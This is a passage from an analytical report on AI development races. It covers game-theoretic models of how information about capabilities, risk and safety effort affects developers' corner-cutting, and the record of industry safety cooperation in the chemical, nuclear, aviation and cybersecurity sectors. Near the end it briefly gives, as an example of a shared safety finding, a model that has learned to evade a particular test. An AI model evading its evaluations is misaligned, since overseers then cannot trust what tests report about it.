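
1 − µ / [e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / [e(n + 1)µⁿ]

In the example this is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12. With five teams instead of two, it comes to about 67%.

In the example, the race becomes more dangerous with each increase in information. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. But their formulas don't always rank the levels of information this way. The table shows the risk of disaster with two teams at other values.

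| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | No information | Own capability only | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, full information is safer than knowing only one's own capability, because it prevents some of the cases where a team may cut corners in a race it was going to win or lose anyway. When capability matters more, knowing only one's own capability is safer again. A winner that doesn't know its rival's capability takes risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. With full information, it takes risks whenever the two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong, and that happens more often.

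Complete ignorance of capabilities is always the safest condition in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it is no longer possible. In 2013 they could say that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Ten years later, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cited experiments in which the performance of neural networks rose in a regular way with the computing power used. Each developer now roughly knows its own capabilities, so the practical choice is whether to keep them secret or disclose them. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams need to reach agreements, an effect their model leaves out.

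### What changes when luck matters

In that model the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but dropped this assumption. Their players are two states developing a dangerous military technology, though the same structure fits two companies. If k is a player's score, Alder's probability of winning is:

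exp(m·k<sub>Alder</sub>) / [exp(m·k<sub>Alder</sub>) + exp(m·k<sub>Birch</sub>)]

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If Alder's score is 0.2 higher than Birch's, Alder wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

This one change reverses the result over a wide range. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches 6, and more dangerous above that. Openness reduces competition when rivals discover they are far apart, because the laggard sees little point in taking risks to catch up and the leader has room to be careful. But if they discover they are close, they cut corners to get ahead, and how much they cut depends on what a small lead is worth. When luck plays a large part, even level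 rivals gain little by sacrificing safety, so openness makes the race safer on balance.

Publishing capabilities therefore does harm when the rivals are nearly level, a small lead almost guarantees victory, and losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. Jensen and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier paper, give much the same summary.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and people are confident about what further effort will achieve. The regular returns to computing power suggest that m is high for AI. But a narrow loss is less disastrous if latecomers can copy the leader.

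Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb could soon be built. Secrecy and spending increased, and the United States went ahead with its first test even though Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities could calm the race now but make it more dangerous later.

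Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the rest of their argument with Cold War cases. The United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and gave its own low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then learned that it was narrowly behind, and launched a satellite within four months. In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. The Americans believed they were behind and built faster. In 1961, when they found out their estimates were wrong, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

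These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and each has other explanations. The missile case is an odd example of private information, because the problem was a boast that the other side took seriously. It may be more useful as a warning about exaggerated claims of progress, which AI companies have commercial reasons to make.

Both models so far assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can go wrong. Each player is then less careful, because its own precautions protect it from only part of the danger. Suppose both players' precautions count equally towards preventing a disaster and enmity is 0.9. If neither player knows its capability, safety is 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count, unless conditions were favourable enough for complete safety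 to begin with. AI probably resembles this version more closely, since a company in second place also trains and releases powerful models.

### Paying a rival with knowledge

The leader in a race can also offer information in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, analyses a bargain in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The idea comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. The treaty helps to explain why only nine of the about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so, but alliances also played a part, and some critics think that civilian aid spread weapons technology.

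In their model, two states accumulate knowledge over many rounds of research. Each advance brings some immediate benefit, but some turn out to have side effects that harm both states. The first state to reach a major milestone gains a large advantage. When the leader shares what it has already tested, the laggard progresses without repeating the leader's research or mistakes. The leader then has one fewer rival to worry about, so it has less reason to deploy an advance before studying it.

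According to *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards of pre-eminence are high, rivals can strike a bargain to avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is almost level has a good chance of winning and would demand a lot in return for giving up that chance. If the laggard is far behind, it poses so little threat that the leader has no reason to offer it anything.

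If a leader offered its rival money to leave the race, neither side could rely on the deal. If the leader pays by instalments, the laggard can foresee that the payments will stop once it is too far behind to catch up. If the leader pays in one sum, the laggard can take the money and go on racing. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep it. Stafford and Trager find that this bargain can work even if neither side can observe the other perfectly. One reason may be that a leader can hide a discovery only by not turning it into products, which limits what it gains from cheating.

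Under OpenAI's 2018 pledge, by contrast, the company that had fallen behind would stop competing and help a project that was about to build artificial general intelligence. A leading company that shared its research would give away a commercial advantage, so it would need confidence that the laggard had really stopped. If the laggard kept racing, sharing could do harm by making the race closer. In a model of subsidies for computing power, Jensen and colleagues find that help which brings developers' capabilities closer together is not beneficial when better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, because both developers are then tempted to cut corners.

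### Three levels of danger

None of these models covers what happens when developers learn that the technology is more dangerous than they thought. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, gives the clearest answer, because the outcome it models depends entirely on the size of the danger.

In this model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. It advances at a fixed speed, g, less than 1, so a racing firm eventually passes it. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, the chance of a disaster per unit of time, may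 rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

Each firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind goes at full speed to catch up. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, but then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the two firms are level, both wait for safety to catch up and then advance with it.

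An example from the paper has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. Suppose both firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. If they race together instead of pacing together, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, so they gain only if the hazard is below 0.5. If the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 1.0, because it also loses ground to its rival. It gains by slowing down alone only if the hazard is above 1.0.

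These two figures separate three regions. Because the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would give a permanent race the same value to the firms as the changing rate does.

| Effective hazard in the example | Equilibria | Effect of the firms' expectations of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | None, because both earn more by racing than by pacing |
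| Between 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing and pacing | They determine which one happens |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only | Little, because slowing down pays even against a rival set on racing |

At an effective hazard of 0.9, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm (in units of its current profit) and permanent racing about 0.345, so both firms would prefer to pace. But if a firm slightly in the lead slowed down while its rival kept racing, and resumed racing when the rival caught up, it would get 0.340. That is only 1.5% less than it would get by racing from the start, but the difference is enough to keep a firm racing if it expects its rival to race.

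Public statements of concern and evidence about risk therefore have different effects. If companies believe the hazard is 0.4, a joint statement can't slow them down, because neither wants to slow down. Evidence that the hazard is 0.8 would make pacing possible but wouldn't guarantee it. A joint statement could then matter, because the companies need to expect restraint from each other. The risk-dominance argument suggests that, without such a statement, small doubts can favour racing. Evidence that the hazard is 1.2 would be enough to slow them down without a joint statement.

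Faster safety research has a similar effect without changing anyone's opinion of the danger. If g rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the two cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant hazard of 0.8, which allowed both racing and pacing before, now allows only pacing. This supports sharing safety findings, provided they speed up safety more than capabilities.

The firms in the model know the hazard from the start and agree about it, so the model can only compare a race known to be mild with one known to be dangerous. It doesn't cover what happens if evidence convinces one firm and not the other. A warning may also come too late to have any effect. If both firms are already far beyond the safety threshold, they race even under the pacing plan, because waiting for safety to catch up would leave them in danger for too long.

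The firms also care only about their own profits. A race in the lowest region is good for both of them but could be terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they took the wider harm into account.

### Models that nobody outside can see

So far, the firms in the model see each other's progress immediately. In reality, a company's best AI system may exist for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model with a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and releasing it, and the rival sees the capability only on release.

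Pacing in the middle region relies on a threat. Each firm paces as long as the other appears to, and races if it discovers that the other has sped up. If detection lags by L units of time, a firm that secretly speeds up has a lead of L(1 − g) by the time its rival finds out, and the rival will not close it because it can go no faster than full speed. The longer the lag, the more a firm gains by cheating, and beyond some limit the threat no longer deters it.

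In the example above, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time when the hazard is a constant 0.9, or about 0.20 when it is 0.7. Companies that are less worried need to see much more of each other's work to maintain the same restraint. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at every lag, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag.

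A shorter lag makes restraint possible but can't ensure it, because racing remains an equilibrium however quickly the firms see each other's progress. The result is still the best theoretical argument for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and track its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that this scrutiny could shorten or eliminate the lag. They assume that an unreleased model brings neither profit nor danger, which may understate the problem. A company can use such a model in its own research, where it might speed up progress and do damage.

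Visibility can help here because the firms watch each other continuously and can retaliate in response to what they see. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, where full information about capabilities makes races more dangerous, each player chooses its level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. Seeing a rival's capabilities is more likely to slow a race if the companies already have an understanding that they could enforce through retaliation.

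### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, studies the speed of news and the level of trust when firms stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

Suppose the hazard is already high enough that each firm would prefer to stop if its rival also stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and knows the other is rational, they can coordinate easily. A firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go on.

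If news travels slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps advancing and the danger continues. In the paper's main example, firms can race forever if it takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to discover that a rival has stopped. If news travels faster than that, both eventually stop, but each would still prefer to stop second because that firm ends up ahead. As news gets faster, the advantage of stopping second shrinks, and so does the delay before they stop.

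Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or would never stop, whatever the danger. If the probability that the rival is rational is low enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate probabilities, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. At high probabilities, stopping first is worthwhile, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. For example, if each firm thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being rational, and news takes 2 units of time to arrive on average, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most about 4%.

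Faster news doesn't always help when there is doubt. Suppose that both firms plan to stop on the same day. Either could keep going, wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, and then stop. The faster the news, the less it costs to wait, so the more tempting this is. If both wait, neither stops. In the same example, suppose that each firm puts the probability that its rival is rational at about 8%:

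- If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, stopping together is an equilibrium, though racing forever is another.
- If news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, only racing forever is left.
- If news takes less than about 0.6 units, a firm has reason to stop first, since a rational rival will follow quickly.

A figure as low as 8% can support restraint in this example only because stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, while racing forever is worth about 1.2. These numbers don't describe real companies, but the same pattern might apply to them. A modest improvement in monitoring could encourage distrustful companies to wait for each other, while a much larger improvement would let one of them stop first.

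In *Racing to Ruin*, a greater hazard normally makes firms stop sooner, but Fudenberg and Koh describe an important exception. Suppose that the danger remains after everyone has stopped, because the technology already built could still cause a disaster. Stopping then avoids only the additional danger from going further. A firm should stop when the growth in profit from going further is no more than:

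(rate at which the hazard is rising) / (discount rate + current hazard)

With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rising at a rate of 0.05, the limit is 0.25 if the current hazard is 0.1. A firm whose profits would grow at a rate of 0.2 is below that limit and should stop. If the current hazard is 0.4, the limit is 0.1 and the same firm should carry on. It then expects so little future, whether or not it stops, that it has less to lose by going further. (In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger also outlasts a pause, but safety research eventually ends it.) So evidence that the next step is dangerous should slow a race, while a message that disaster is already likely whatever anyone does could speed it up.

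### Warnings that advertise the prize

A more familiar objection to risk warnings is that people learn from them how powerful AI could be. Someone who hears that a technology could overturn the balance of power, or help its owner defeat any rival, learns why it would be dangerous for others to have it first. In the payoff table, the warning may lower d, the value of mutual racing, but it also raises c, the value of racing alone.

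Fudenberg and Koh's models allow for both effects. In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher hazard brings forward the latest point at which firms stop, and larger gains from further development push it back. The cutoffs in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* show how a warning could fail to slow a race. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, a warning that raises a constant hazard from 0.9 to 1.2 should end the race. But suppose the warning also persuades the firms that capability is worth more than they thought, raising α to 3.5. The cutoffs are then 1.25 and 1.75, and racing is the only outcome at a hazard of 1.2, even though both firms take the danger more seriously than before.

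The warning may also attract newcomers. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, under full information, going from two teams to five raised the risk of disaster from 42% to 67%. The history of the atomic bomb also gives the objection some support. Albert Einstein urged Roosevelt to look into nuclear weapons because he feared that Germany would build one, and he later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

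However, the potential rewards of leading in AI are already well known. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's remark, reported in 2017, that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Companies also promote the power of their models in order to sell them. Another warning adds little to this publicity, and the people who most need to hear about the risks are already in the race.

The content of a warning probably matters more than whether anyone gives it. A test showing that a model can design a weapon reveals both a danger and an advantage. If a test instead shows that developers can't reliably control a model, winning looks less valuable, because the winner would have the uncontrolled model. This second kind of evidence lowers c along with d and gives nobody a new reason to enter the race.

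### What each kind of information should do

News about a rival's safety effort can slow a race or speed it up, because a company may respond to caution by matching it or by exploiting it. Suppose Alder and Birch are equally capable in the race where the best score wins. If Birch's safety level is 0.8, Alder can win with a level just below 0.8. If Birch's is 0.3, Alder has to go below 0.3. A company with a careful rival can therefore stay fairly careful, but each has a reason to be slightly less careful than the other, and repeated small cuts can bring both to the lowest safety level. Players in the 2026 race experiment tended to copy their rival's last choice, which is at least consistent with this.

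A company's restraint while it is behind may also be a poor guide to what it will do if it catches up. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. It finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

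The table lists the models' predictions for each kind of information. The predictions about intentions also depend on the rival believing what it hears.

| What developers learn | When it should slow the race | When it should fail or speed the race up |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk:** the technology is more dangerous than they thought | Both accept the evidence, and stopping or waiting would remove the danger (Fudenberg and Koh) | The danger would remain after stopping, safety is already too far behind, or the news also makes winning look more valuable |
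| **Capability:** how advanced a rival is | The rivals are far apart or luck plays a large part (Emery-Xu and colleagues); the leader shares knowledge and the laggard leaves the race (Stafford and Trager); or firms can respond quickly to a rival that breaks away (Fudenberg and Koh) | The rivals are close, a small lead almost guarantees victory, and losing is nearly as bad as a disaster (Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues) |
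| **Safety effort:** how careful a rival is, or whether it has stopped | A rival would notice any cut in safety soon enough to respond, or would soon follow a company that stopped first (Fudenberg and Koh) | Each can win by being slightly less careful than the other (Armstrong and colleagues), or distrustful companies each wait to see the other stop (Fudenberg and Koh) |
| **Intention:** whether a rival would hold back if others did | The danger is in the middle range, where racing and pacing are both possible (Fudenberg and Koh) | The danger is low enough that both prefer to race, or a company learns that its rival will never stop |

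## What did codes of conduct and shared safety data achieve in other hazardous industries?

Chemical companies, nuclear operators, airlines and banks were cooperating on safety long before AI developers considered it. American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care, and nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Pilots report their mistakes in confidence, and airlines pool their flight data. Companies in many industries use information-sharing centres to warn each other about cyberattacks.

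| | What members shared | Who could see it | What happened to those who fell short | What changed in measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible Care** | A public code, and yearly self-assessments | The public saw the code; the trade association saw the assessments | Pressure from peers, but no expulsions in the 1990s | Pollution fell no faster at members, and perhaps more slowly; accidents may have fallen |
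| **INPO** | Inspection results and lessons from incidents | Chief executives saw every plant's grade; the insurer could see them too | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, and in serious cases a report to the regulator | Large improvements, but no comparison group |
| **Aviation reporting** | Reports of errors, and flight data | Anyone could read the error reports, without names; each airline saw only how its flight data compared with the industry's | Protection for those who reported honest mistakes | Fatal accidents fell sharply, for several reasons at once |
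| **Cybersecurity centres** | Warnings about attacks and weaknesses | Other members | Usually nothing | Little evidence either way |

### A code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe. In 1989 the main US chemical association made following its Responsible Care code a condition of membership.

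The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. These described what a company should do without specifying the results it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment that nobody outside the company had to verify. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had not done so by the end of the 1990s, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another.

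In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether a code like this changed anything. They used the emissions data that US factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much each plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far it was above or below that figure. This let them compare the progress of members and non-members.

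Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. So were large companies and those with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler statistical models, but the difference was not significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

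The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to companies that hadn't joined. They also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which made them look dirtier than they were.

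Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if local rules force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less because it already has to do some of the work. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, and any change in that plant's pollution is more likely to be an effect of membership.

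By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to more than three years of lost progress. The exact figure is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft that covered fewer plants, found no effect in most of its estimates and an increase of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size in several others. The method also assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

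### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution didn't

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. An alternative method, which compared members with similar non-members, gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

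The larger estimate needs some caution. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, member plants had more accidents than others, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. Membership appears to have helped only because the statistical model implies that the same plants would have had 4.31 without it, nearly four times the rate of non-members. The data also included only 304 accidents. The main result was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

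The difference between accidents and pollution, if real, has a plausible explanation. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and legal claims, and that attentive managers can prevent many of them fairly cheaply. The programme encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign the yearly reports and answer to their peers. Cutting pollution often required expensive new equipment, and many of the emissions were legal, so companies gained little from reducing them. In terms of the payoff table, avoiding accidents was in a company's interest whatever its rivals did, whereas cutting pollution was closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A code may usefully help companies do what is already in their interest, but it doesn't solve the collective action problem.

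Criticism of the programme led the association to change it. By 2002, the industry was telling its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced outside verification in a new security programme (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Third-party certification became mandatory in 2005. Many of the critics had asked for this, but it seems to have achieved little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. An inspector who finds a company's management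 system sound may have no reason to object to its emissions.

The programme did seem to protect companies from one another's bad publicity. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the companies set up their self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had warned that companies that share a reputation can protect it by changing what people think of them, whereas fishermen who share a fishery must protect the fish.

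### Inspections by rivals

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 threatened the whole American nuclear industry. The presidential commission that investigated it told operators to set and police their own standards, and within two months they had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other*, by political scientist Joseph Rees, gave the first detailed account of what followed. As its title suggests, an accident at the worst plant could ruin even the best operators. That gave the best operators reason to worry about the others, but it did not by itself give careless operators any more reason to improve.

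The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which considered INPO as a model for oil companies, described INPO's inspections as they worked around 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were staff from other companies' plants who joined for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. INPO then removed the site's name and shared useful lessons with all the other plants.

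Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

This meeting made the grades common knowledge among the people who could act on them, because everyone in the room could see who else knew. If INPO had instead written to each executive separately, the head of a weak plant might have hoped that the others hadn't noticed. One chief executive said the arrangement gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other companies might then lend staff to the plant to help it catch up.

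Besides avoiding embarrassment, operators had financial and regulatory reasons to improve. They insured their plants through a company they jointly owned, which could see the grades and charged lower premiums to plants that did well. An operator that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. INPO also notified the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, if it found serious problems at a plant, and the regulator could shut the plant down. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, who quote him, report that INPO had revealed its assessment of a plant to the regulator twice and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

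Even with this backing, INPO could be slow. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. The leaders of the company that ran the plant did not lose their jobs until 1988, after a shutdown.

### What nuclear operators can't prove

The industry's record improved. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' total radiation exposure and industrial accident rates had both fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

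These are the industry's own figures, and INPO was only one possible cause. Regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, engineers learned from experience, and plants make more money when they run without interruption. Every US nuclear operator has belonged to INPO since the beginning, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could with Responsible Care, which many companies didn't join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries, because almost all the firms join a programme at the same time. The grades are also confidential, so outsiders can't check whether plants with better grades have fewer problems.

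The system has missed at least one grave danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin layer of metal. Lochbaum (2017) writes that a breach could have led to an accident worse than Three Mile Island, and that managers had repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. INPO had by then been inspecting plants for two decades, and it responded with recommendations on safety culture, which it says every US plant has carried out.

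### Protecting people who admit mistakes

Nuclear inspectors look for problems, but in aviation the person who made the mistake is often the only one who knows about it. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early, but landed safely. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew who had not heard about the incident made the same mistake and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

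The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in reports, and NASA removes identifying details before publishing them. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people. It also waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, unless they committed a crime or had an accident.

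In 2007 the FAA and the airlines added a second system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, which pools data from aircraft recorders with reports from airline staff. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. An airline can compare its performance with the industry's, but it cannot see how individual rivals perform.

According to the FAA, the risk of dying in an accident on a US airline fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The agency credits a joint safety group of government and industry, along with new aircraft, new regulations and other work. Pooled flight data can't explain most of the improvement, since that system began only near the end of the period. The number of confidential reports isn't a reliable measure of safety either, because reporting is voluntary. A rise might mean more mistakes or more trust in the system among pilots. The best evidence that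 sharing works comes from individual cases like the one at Dulles, where a warning to other airlines could plausibly have saved a plane.

Sharing data doesn't ensure that anybody acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation found that existing records contained 15,214 close approaches between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years. The FAA closed the helicopter route only after the crash.

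### When members listen but don't contribute

Members of cybersecurity centres can benefit without contributing, a problem that the nuclear operators largely avoided. From 1998 the US government encouraged the owners of banks, power grids and other essential services to form centres where they could warn one another about attacks. A bank that reports a break-in helps other banks defend themselves, but the report takes staff time, and the bank risks embarrassment or a lawsuit if the news gets out.

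Suppose that ten companies belong to a centre and each can send in one report. A company that reports loses 1, and each of the other nine gains 0.5. If everyone reports, each company gains 4.5 and loses 1, for a total of 3.5. A company that reads the others' reports but sends none gets 4.5. Each company does better by not reporting, whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which no one reports and everyone gets 0. If the centre instead lets only companies that report read the others' reports, a company that doesn't report gets 0, and reporting is the better choice once at least three others report.

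In a 2003 model by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, companies that share what they know can spend less on security and may still be better protected. But without a further incentive, each company refuses to share and tries to benefit from the others' spending, so they all invest too little. In a more hopeful 2005 model by Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable in industries where products are close substitutes. Fierce competition therefore need not prevent sharing, provided that what companies share protects them all without giving away an advantage.

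The available evidence on contributions looks more like the first model. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending warnings to the Department of Homeland Security's automated exchange, though many more were connected to it. An industry's own centre may get more contributions than this government scheme did, because its members know each other and notice who never shares. This is hard to check because the centres keep most of their records private. Showing that they prevent attacks is even harder, because nobody can count the break-ins that a warning stopped.

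### What the better programmes had in common

King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) argues that effective programmes draw on outside pressure, evaluate members clearly and impartially, and give them a forum for negotiating changes to the rules. INPO fits this well. Responsible Care after 2005 fits it in part, but certification had no measurable effect. The difference probably lies in what the inspectors examined and what followed from their findings. INPO's teams watched people run the plant and graded it, and a bad grade cost the operator money, hurt its standing and could bring in the regulator.

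The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill took a more favorable view of Responsible Care and attributed its success more to peer pressure than to formal penalties. Peer pressure may have helped reduce accidents, but the evidence suggests it didn't reduce pollution. Executives who met regularly to discuss a problem still didn't solve it when the solution was expensive and nobody could make them pay for it.

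The nuclear and aviation programmes also controlled who learned what. Nuclear operators could be frank because their grades stayed private, and pilots because NASA removed their names. In both industries, the information still reached people who could act on it. Responsible Care, by contrast, let the public read companies' promises but not their self-assessments. Researchers discovered how little the promises had achieved only because a separate law required companies to publish their emissions.

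### How AI differs

The small number of leading AI developers is a clear advantage, because a handful of companies can meet more easily than 26 chief executives, and far more easily than the 160 or so chemical companies that belonged to Responsible Care in 1996. AI developers may also share a reputation, as nuclear operators do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry, and that no single company has enough reason to prevent it.

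Nuclear operators had little to gain from a rival's misfortune, however. Regulation limited competition between them, so one operator could teach another to run its reactor better without losing customers. INPO's members also agreed not to use what they learned for commercial advantage. AI developers compete directly, and a safety finding can reveal what a company's unreleased model can do. Rivals who are warned that a new model has learned to evade a particular test, for instance, also learn that the model exists and roughly how capable it is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, cites aviation and nuclear power as precedents, although airlines can pool near-miss data without revealing how to build a better aircraft.

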